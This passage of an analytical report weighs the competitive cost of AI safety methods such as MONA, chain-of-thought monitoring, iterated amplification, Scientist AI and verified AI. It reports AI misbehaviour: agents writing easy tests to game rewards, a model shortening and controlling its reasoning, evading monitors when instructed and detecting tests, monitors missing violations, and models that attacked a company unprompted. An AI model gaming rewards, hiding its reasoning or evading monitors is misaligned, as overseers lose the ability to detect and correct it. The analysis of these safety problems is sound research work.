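where *r* is the reward at each step and *T* is the last step. MONA replaces this with

*r*ᴵ(*t*) + *r*ᴬ(*t*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only as far as the overseer sees the point of the action.

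Under ordinary training, an agent that writes its own tests in one step and its code in the next is rewarded for making the tests easy, because the code will later pass them. Under MONA, the agent is rewarded for the tests only through the overseer's approval, so it gains nothing by making them easy. When Farquhar and colleagues experimented with a task of this kind, the ordinary agent learned to write easy tests and the MONA agent did not. MONA prevented the hack without anyone having to detect it, because training never passed the later reward back to the earlier step.

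The MONA agent earned less of the reward that the ordinary agent had learned to inflate, which is no real loss. But it would lose useful performance when a good first step looks pointless to the overseer. An ordinary agent could find such a step by trial and error and keep it because of what followed, while a MONA agent would drop it. The performance a developer gives up will therefore depend on how far ahead its overseers can judge, and experiments on short tasks can't show how much that would be for agents that do research. The method also leaves the agent free to cheat within a single step, which *MONA* treats as an easier problem.

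### The monitorability tax

A developer can also train on outcomes and then inspect the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides the usefulness of this text into legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The paper used a language model to rate chains of thought on both, and several frontier models of the time scored high.

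Models' written reasoning has already proved useful for investigating a serious failure. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), the policy analyst Peter Wildeford pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

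Keeping this evidence trustworthy limits how a model can be trained. If an automated grader has access to the chain of thought and rewards reasoning that looks honest, the model can learn to produce honest-looking text without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore hides the chain of thought from its graders. As a result, it loses a direct way to correct bad reasoning, because it can reward only the model's actions and final answers.

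Readable reasoning also takes computing power. Inc. Russia, a business publication, described an OpenAI finding that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to get the same result, and this extra computation is called the monitorability tax.

A rough calculation shows when it arises. A language model's computing cost is roughly proportional to its number of active parameters, *N*, multiplied by the number of tokens it writes, *T*. Therefore

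tax = (*N* × *T* for the small model) / (*N* × *T* for the large model) − 1

Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and a model with 100 billion needs 10,000. The small model uses two and a half times as much computation, a tax of 150 percent. If it needed 4,000 tokens, the tax would be zero. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to process very long texts, which would raise the tax, and the computation saved by training a smaller model, which would reduce it.

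Like the cost of safety filters, this tax applies to every request, and customers also wait longer. A company could limit the tax to a small share of its traffic by using the small model only for work where hidden misbehaviour would do the most damage, such as changing its own security systems, and the large model for everything else.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

The pressure against readable text comes partly from how language models work. A transformer, the usual design, passes each token through a stack of layers as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The model then turns the final vector into a token of text, and if a problem needs more processing than one pass allows, the model has to continue through written reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes this conversion as a bottleneck, because a word carries much less information than the vector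 behind it. Researchers have therefore tried to let models continue with the vector itself, and some call the result "neuralese".

Coconut, a design that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, feeds the vector from the model's last layer back in as the next input, so the model can take several reasoning steps without writing any text. Another design, known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer, sends the vector through some of the same layers again before the model writes its next token. A looped research model with 3.5 billion parameters got better results when it ran more loops during use, so a developer can improve performance this way without training a larger model.

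The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explained looping using the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs the same 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without storing a second set of weights. Raschka thought the alarm about looping was overdone, since looping amounts to reusing layers. A conventional 44-layer model would do about as much processing between written tokens.

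Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has proposed a way for developers to report this, building on a Google DeepMind concept called opaque serial depth. This depth is the longest chain of sequential calculations a model can do without passing through something a person can read. By this measure, a looped model is no worse than a conventional model of the same depth. But a developer can make a looped model deeper without the extra weights to train and store that each new layer adds to a conventional model.

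*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that overseers can see less when models reason in vectors, even if nothing in training encourages concealment. It suggested studying hybrid models that reason partly in vectors and partly in text.

At least one frontier developer now uses such a hybrid. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September 2026, uses recurrent depth in part of its architecture, as Kahn reported after The Information broke the story. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues responded that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

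It is uncertain how much a competitor would lose by refusing to use looping. Kahn wrote that studies had found looped models matching standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. By those figures, a developer using the standard design would need two to ten times as much computing power. If that ratio also held for training frontier models, the earlier formula would give a lag of 93 to 310 days at 15-fold annual growth.

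That is probably far too high for Astra's modest looping. Running 100 layers twice takes about as many calculations as running 200 layers once, so the clearest saving is in memory. Understanding AI made the same comparison and suggested that the looped model might reason nearly as well as the deeper one. The memory saving makes the model cheaper to run, but it doesn't put a rival months behind.

Opaque reasoning also makes a model harder for competitors to copy. They can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a practice called distillation, and written reasoning is especially useful for this. A company can therefore have reason to hide part of a model's reasoning even when doing so saves no computing power.

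### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists the model's reduced monitorability, relative to its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, among the most important facts about the launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the measurements. In each test, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed its answer. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. If the score is the product of the two shares, a monitor that catches 90 percent of real cases and clears 80 percent of innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

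Monitors generally did better when the model wrote more, and much better when they had its reasoning than when they had only its actions. They did worse with Astra's chain of thought than with Sol's at most lengths. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. On several tests the gap largely closed when the two models' chains of thought were equally long. On two tests it remained, because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that the researchers' intervention had shifted. Monitors that had only actions did somewhat better with Astra than with Sol.

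Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning, so it needs to write less. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this ability in 14 earlier models by preventing them from reasoning in text. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The question length at which models succeed half the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that Astra may have raised it about tenfold, to roughly half an hour if the two sets of tests are comparable. At one doubling a year, a tenfold increase would have taken more than three years.

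Astra also has more control over the form of its reasoning. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models struggled to control their chains of thought, which was reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily disguise it. The company measures this control by telling a model to reason in a particular form, such as only in lowercase, while solving a problem. When chains of thought were around 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent. Astra also sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring.

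The causes are only partly clear. OpenAI was fairly confident that graders had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architectural changes did not explain the increase in control. Control rose during reinforcement learning, so hiding the reasoning from graders does not seem to be enough to prevent the increase.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed better behaviour. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor grade what each model did next. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. But Astra gives monitors less information, so some of the improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra also showed signs of detecting that it was in a test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. In tasks where neither model showed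 such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, so test awareness is less likely to explain the whole difference.

The company responded to the decline by monitoring more. It now runs a misalignment monitor on every use of Astra that involves tools, both internally and for customers, at what OpenAI called a "significant compute cost". Controlled development therefore adds an expense to ordinary commercial use, and that expense grows with every customer who gives the model tools.

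Reading a model's reasoning does not always help a monitor catch violations. In a simulation by the AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which an older model, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that it missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also read the full reasoning. The institute warned that models from one family may share blind spots. The number of records is unknown, and other tests have found that reading the reasoning helps, so the result supports combining different monitors more than it supports ignoring the reasoning.

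### Whether developers can avoid the loss

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that monitorability declines for several reasons, so a developer probably could not preserve it just by refusing to use looping. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes both improve a model's ability to reason without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The paper acknowledged that these two abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

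Developers track the quality of pretraining with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its recent models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) collects evidence that each improvement in perplexity reliably increases what models can do without written reasoning.

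This makes the tax much harder to avoid, because lower perplexity is also the main source of general capability. A developer that wants to keep its models dependent on written reasoning would have to stay with a weaker base model and make up the difference with longer chains of thought. The tax would grow with each generation as rivals' base models improve, because the developer would need more text to keep up, and on some problems even unlimited text might not be enough.

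Training may be able to recover part of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, described an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. In terms of information theory, the reward is based on

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y* for a given prompt, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is what remains after reading the chain of thought *C*. A chain of thought that is always empty earns nothing. Because the method uses no monitor, the model has no monitor to learn to please. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.

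However, a chain of thought can contain information about the output without giving an honest account of the reasons for it. For example, one that only stated the answer in advance would score very well on this formula. The method would also have to work on models as capable as Astra, whose chains of thought are short because it can do without them.

OpenAI has said that it will not accept further degradation in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. Three safety researchers whom the company dismissed around the start of October 2026 wanted a stricter rule. They wrote in an open letter, reported by Understanding AI, that frontier companies should not adopt developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive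 information, which they dispute.

A limit at OpenAI would not bind other companies. Kahn reported that Kokotajlo told Pachocki other companies might go further with opaque architectures even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Without a standard, a company that kept its models readable would pay the monitorability tax while its competitors sold cheaper answers.

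## Can AI designed to be controllable compete with autonomous agents?

Developers could supervise a system that acts by itself by reading its reasoning, or they could build a system with less freedom from the start. Such a system might only answer questions, work within fixed limits, or act only after a proof shows that the action is safe. These designs should be easier to control, but they have to compete with agents that plan and act over many steps without waiting for human approval.

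### The case that tools lose to agents

The best-known argument against restricted systems comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI calculates and reports, and a person decides what to do with the report. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it. An agent AI would do the same calculation and then drive the car.

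Half of Gwern's argument is economic. People ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, so a system that takes them there is worth more than one that only advises them. A person in the loop also limits speed. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, faster software can at most double the system's speed.

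A person working with an AI may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other half of the argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly 1,000 to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line. It needs only about ten if it can choose each example, because it can halve the remaining interval every time. Choice matters even more when success is rare. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system limited to that dataset could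 hardly learn to grip anything.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions. He concedes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also concerns the best possible systems, but a developer has to compare the ones it can build on a given budget.

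A more serious weakness is that Gwern defines action too broadly. His examples include a network concentrating on part of its input and software choosing the settings for a training run, but a tool that never acts on the outside world can do both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Those games took place inside a computer, and a developer could train a system the same way but release only a tool that suggests moves. Agents' learning advantage is harder to match when the system needs new information from laboratories, factories or customers.

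Language models provide evidence for both sides. They are pretrained on a fixed body of text, which is how a tool learns, but the recent shift towards post-training, much of it by trial and error, fits Gwern's prediction. The economic half of his argument is stronger because it holds even if tools and agents are equally intelligent.

### What human approval costs

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions of 30 seconds each. Working alone, it finishes in 50 minutes. If every action waits two minutes for a person's approval, the job takes 250 minutes. If only five actions need approval, it takes 60. In general,

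total time = *n* × *a* + *k* × *w*

where *n* is the number of actions, *a* the time per action, *k* the number of approvals and *w* the wait for each. The right-hand column below shows what happens when the agent becomes ten times faster and the person does not.

| Actions that need approval | Total at 30 seconds per action | Total at 3 seconds per action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
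| 5 | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 100 | 250 minutes | 205 minutes |

Five approvals add a fifth to the slower agent's time but triple the faster agent's. As agents get faster, a rule that adds little delay today could therefore come to take up most of the time a task needs, even if no one tightens it. If everything needs approval, the tenfold speedup saves only 18 percent of the total time.

A company can make up for some of the delay by running many jobs at once, so that one agent works while another waits. This helps with a backlog of separate tasks, such as customer complaints. It helps much less with a chain of experiments in which each result determines the next.

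The difficult part is choosing the right five actions. If one action in the hundred is dangerous and the developer picks five at random for review, the reviewer has only a 5 percent chance of seeing it. Even a reviewer who sees it may approve it, because, as Gwern notes, people check less carefully as they come to trust a system. Selective approval requires little enough human review to compete, but its safety depends mostly on whatever selects the actions.

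### Many bounded services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that many specialised services, rather than a single mind pursuing goals, could together supply the capabilities of advanced AI. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as producing a limited result with limited resources in a limited time, whereas an open-ended agent has no such limits.

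A company could use one service to search the literature for drug candidates, another to predict their toxicity, and a third to plan a laboratory test. Each would stop after delivering its result and would not need a goal that outlasted the task. Drexler did not want to ban agents. In a passage that EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes, he treats them as one kind of product among others and as unnecessary for progress in AI.

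The difficulty is who combines the services. If a person carries each result to the next service, the approval delay returns. If software does it, choosing each step from the last result until the drug is ready, the whole system behaves like an agent even though its parts do not. Drexler's limits would still be useful. An agent with a fixed budget, a deadline and access to only one database can do less damage than an agent without these limits, and it leaves records at each handover that people can inspect.

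The industry has since moved partly in Drexler's direction by selling AI for bounded tasks, but companies usually build these products on a few very general models instead of training a separate one for each task. Limiting a product therefore doesn't limit what the underlying model can do, and a competitor can offer the same model with looser limits.

### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, who popularised the term "alignment tax", proposed a way to train a general model while keeping people in charge of what it learns. In *An Unaligned Benchmark* (2018), he wrote that such a method should produce an aligned system that can compete with what ordinary, possibly unaligned training would produce. The further a method falls short of this, he argued, the greater the pressure on everyone to abandon it.

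Iterated amplification starts with a person and a weak model. Suppose the person has to work out whether a 300-page contract obliges a company to pay a penalty. They can't do this quickly alone, but they can divide the question into smaller ones about particular clauses, give these to copies of the model, and combine the answers. The person and the copies together form an "amplified" system more capable than either alone.

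Next, the developer trains a new model to produce the amplified system's answers directly. The person then works with copies of the new model on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If each question splits into five, a model trained through ten rounds would ideally imitate a tree with 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) small questions at the bottom. Yet each training answer in each round needs only five calls to the previous model, so the method could become very capable with a tolerable amount of computation.

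Amplification could still fall short of ordinary training. Errors in one round can carry over into the next, and some skills may not divide into parts. For example, an experienced doctor may recognise an illness from a combination of faint signs without being able to list the questions that led to the diagnosis. Outcome-based training can reinforce such a skill, but amplification needs someone to work out how to break the problem down.

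Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018). A program stood in for the person. The model learned to solve the tasks without seeing correct answers to the full problems, and it learned at most modestly more slowly than it did when trained on those answers. This is the comparison Christiano's standard calls for, but programmers already knew how to divide these problems.

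OpenAI researchers tried a related approach on a much larger model in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarise sections of a book and then to summarise the summaries. The model's summaries matched human-written ones for about 5 percent of books. Many read more like lists of events than coherent accounts, as one would expect when no step deals with the whole text. Neither experiment compared a general assistant built by amplification with one built by ordinary training, so they leave open whether the method can meet Christiano's standard in commercial use.

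### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system whose core would not be an agent. It would explain and predict the world without having goals in it. They suggested it could assist human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and help with research on building smarter AI safely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now develops it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

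Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the design begins with the training data. Software rewrites most text as a record of who claimed what. For example, an article stating that a drug works becomes a statement that a certain author claimed this on a certain date. The software leaves direct measurements and proven results as plain facts. The system should then treat human writing about goals and deception as evidence to explain, instead of behaviour to copy.

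A neural network called the Predictor learns from this data to estimate

*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*)

which is the probability that a statement *y* is true, given the context *x* and the dataset *D*. For harder questions, another component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges how likely each one is. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance, and they expect it to remove the pressure that could teach a model to manipulate people.

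Finally, separate code decides whether to release an answer. If *H* is a harm that the designers want to prevent, the code withholds the answer when

logit *P*(*H* | release) − logit *P*(*H* | withhold) ≥ *α*

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and *α* is a limit that the designers choose. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The difference is about 1.1, so with a limit of 1 the code withholds the answer, even though harm remains unlikely. A lower limit makes the system safer but leaves more questions unanswered.

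Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar level of error, and *C* is how much training can increase that share. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. If a harmful plan needed 10,000 wrong safety judgements, each with an independent 1 percent chance, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

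They offer that number only as an illustration, since it treats the mistakes as independent. In a real network, the same weights produce every answer, so one distorted concept could cause thousands of similar mistakes. In practice, nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly, so the proof is only as strong as the argument that both are small.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if this is true of the Predictor, it does not show that the system can compete with an agent, because someone else still has to do the work. A user could get the system to do more by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting what happened. But Bengio and colleagues had warned in 2025 that this would turn it into an agent, and their safety proof does not cover agents built around the Predictor, which LawZero is now researching.

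The project is still at an early stage. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not decided on its final product. LawZero's immediate aim was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

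LawZero's research page includes an experiment that tests whether existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. It includes no trained Scientist AI and no comparison with an ordinary model. The claim that the design can match ordinary models in accuracy therefore rests on theory so far. Even for rewriting the data, Bengio and colleagues give only a set of requirements, not a finished algorithm.

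Using the Predictor as a guardrail is the most commercially plausible option, since a customer could keep a capable agent and use the Predictor to select the five actions in a hundred that a person should see. It would then compete with existing monitors and filters, which would be easier than replacing the agent. Each check would require extra computing power, and the guardrail would block some useful actions by mistake.

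### Guaranteed safe AI

A guardrail's estimate of harm can be wrong, and testing may not reveal the error. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues cite this case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to argue that high-risk systems need a quantitative safety guarantee as well as tests. They propose producing the guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

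For a warehouse robot, the world model is a mathematical description of how the robot's movements affect its surroundings, including uncertainty about where people will walk. The specification might be that the robot never comes within half a metre of a person while moving quickly. The verifier tries to prove that a planned movement meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. If it can't find a complete proof, it may still be able to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The robot makes the movement only if the verifier finds a proof or the limit is low enough.

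The approach does not depend on how the developer built the AI that proposes the plan, so it could be the same opaque, outcome-trained model that a less careful competitor uses. This is the best reason to believe Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that such systems could plausibly remain competitive. The developer gives up little capability in training, but has to do the modelling and proofs, and cannot use any good plan that the verifier fails to approve.

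That burden grows quickly outside controlled settings. If the world model has a chance of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With an *ε* of 0.1 percent, the guarantee is 99 percent for ten steps but only 37 percent for a thousand. Long independent tasks, where agents are most valuable, therefore need far more accurate world models than short tasks do.

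Writing the specification is often harder still. Engineers can define a collision, but nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice that works for every chatbot conversation, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and what happens afterward. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using stand-ins that are easier to define, or having AI learn such concepts from people. But a proof about a poor stand-in gives little protection, and a learned concept brings back some of the uncertainty the proof was supposed to remove.

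Engineers already use parts of this approach for aircraft controllers, collision avoidance in robots, and software in medical devices. These are working products, so products with formal guarantees can be commercially viable. But engineers can describe the relevant parts of these products' surroundings in advance, and buyers often have to meet strict safety standards. The products' success is therefore weak evidence that a verified general-purpose agent could keep up with an unverified one.

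### Where checking is cheap

Mathematics is the clearest case in which strict control puts an AI system at little disadvantage. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user states a theorem in Lean, the AI system supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Checking often takes seconds, even if finding the proof takes days.

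No matter how opaque or unpredictable the prover is, the kernel accepts only valid proofs. The developer can therefore train on outcomes without ruling out unusual methods or rewarding false proofs, provided the kernel has no bugs. People then only have to confirm that the formal theorem means what the user intended.

Specifying the desired result is harder in programming. If a developer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input fixes the problem. But a payroll system may need thousands of such conditions, some based on tax law or on company habits that nobody has written down.

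Most paid work has no specification of this kind. A manager who asks an agent to reduce customer complaints wants satisfied customers, not a complaint form that is harder to find. The result may take months to appear, and many other events will affect it. Until someone can state such a goal precisely enough to prove that a plan meets it, a person or another model has to judge the agent's actions. The faster the agent works, the greater the burden on any person doing the judging.

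## What sets the pace, and do small leads grow?

A developer that waits for human approval falls further behind when its rivals move quickly. Their pace depends on money, computing power, better methods and the ideas they take from one another. National rivalry adds pressure because governments fear that slowing their own companies would let another country get ahead.

### Money and computing power

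Revenue pays for chips, chips make better models possible, and better models bring in more revenue. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026.

Part of that rise comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up even if neither company grew faster than before. The total can keep accelerating only if Anthropic stays near its old growth rate at a much larger size. Its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters.

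Companies are also investing ahead of revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from the year before, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter results.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimated in the second quarter of 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That is about fivefold a year, the same rate the earlier calculations assumed for training, although much of this capacity serves customers instead. Growth could be this fast partly because factories already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year could switch to AI chips, which they can do only once.

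A cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars to develop, and Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much. It judges that three of the five have had little success. A rich developer can therefore fall behind for reasons unrelated to safety, which makes it hard to tell from a company's position how much its safety checks slow it down.

### Better methods, and how they spread

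A more efficient training method has the same effect as more chips, but unlike chips, it spreads to other developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind and keeps up with less effort.

Developers that are behind can benefit from the leaders' work in several ways. They can read published research, hear about promising techniques through personal contacts, or steal a model's weights. They can also wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice environments for perhaps a tenth of the original price. Another method is distillation, which means training on a rival model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its models that it attributed to Chinese developers. In September, it described a campaign by Alibaba involving 151 million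 exchanges. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

The think tank IFP estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. This should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The formula used earlier for delays gives nearly the same lead before distillation, since ln(16)/ln(15) is 1.02 years, or about 12 months. But converting computing power into time depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, and on that basis a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of 14 to 29 months.

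To make copying harder, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99 percent. The measures protect some abilities better than others. A customer who uses a model to write software can still see every file it edits and every test it runs, and a competitor can train on those actions without the hidden reasoning.

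### National rivalry

Rivalry between the United States and China affects both the supply of chips and political support for restraint. US export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September 2026 that Chinese companies could still rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on rentals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has fewer chips.

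A larger lead does not necessarily ease the pressure to move fast. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. None had a clear answer. If no lead is ever considered enough, the rivalry will push developers forward as much at a lead of twelve months as at a lead of six.

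### How far apart developers are

The lead among the top developers changes often. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, its Capabilities Index, and counted 17 changes in first place between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. This count doesn't measure how large each lead was, since overtaking by one point counts as much as overtaking by ten.

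Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He knows how good Anthropic's unreleased models are, but probably not how good his competitors' are. He was also explaining why a six-week delay was a substantial sacrifice, and it looks more substantial if rivals are close behind.

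Epoch estimates that Chinese models trail US models by an average of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Epoch dates models by their public release, but US companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the lag, as a personal estimate.

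Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so open-weight and Chinese models overlap heavily. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. By late November, Tom's Hardware thought that chip restrictions and defences against distillation might stretch this to nine months. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, then scored the best public model at 65 on its Intelligence Index and the best Chinese one at 47. That 18-point gap doesn't convert directly into months, and the company had recently changed its tests in a way that put Chinese models slightly further behind.

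Rankings can exaggerate small differences. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was third on the same index in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because several US companies had released new models, not because it had become worse. When scores are close together, a few points can move a model down many places.

An average lag also hides differences between fields. ChinaTalk considers Chinese developers closest to the frontier in agentic coding, the ability most useful for building the next model. Nearly all these measures rely on tasks with checkable answers, so they are least informative about long, loosely defined work.

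### When a lag grows

As in the earlier calculation of delays, a follower on the same growth path as the leader stays the same time behind. But the ratio between their capabilities, measured in effective compute, is

*R* = *g*^*L*

where *g* is the yearly growth factor and *L* is the lag in years. Faster growth makes the same lag matter more:

| Lag | *R* if *g* = 4 | *R* if *g* = 15 | *R* if *g* = 100 |
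|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 2.2 | 4.9 | 15 |

A customer might hardly notice a ratio of 1.4, but a ratio of 15 could mean the leader's system can do whole categories of work that the follower's can't.

The lag grows if the follower is slower every month. A developer that always runs at 90 percent of the leader's speed loses a tenth of a month each month, so it is 2.4 months behind after two years and six months behind after five. A permanent burden therefore eventually sets a developer back further than a single delay, even if the two look equally small in the first year.

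Copying works in the other direction, and it works better the further behind a developer is, because there is more to copy. A simple model puts the two effects together:

monthly change in lag = (1 − *c*) − *k* × *L*

Here *L* is the lag in months, *c* is the speed of the follower's own research as a fraction of the leader's, and *k* is the share of the lag that copying removes each month. The lag stops growing when it reaches (1 − *c*)/*k*. With invented values of 0.6 for *c* and 0.06 for *k*, it settles at 6.7 months. Without copying, the same follower would fall another 4.8 months behind every year.

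This could explain why the gap between the United States and China has stayed near seven months despite a large difference in computing power. It also suggests that better defences against copying could widen the gap considerably. If they halved *k*, the gap would settle at 13.3 months. A careful developer at 90 percent of the leader's speed would settle only 1.7 months behind if it could copy as easily as the Chinese companies in this example.

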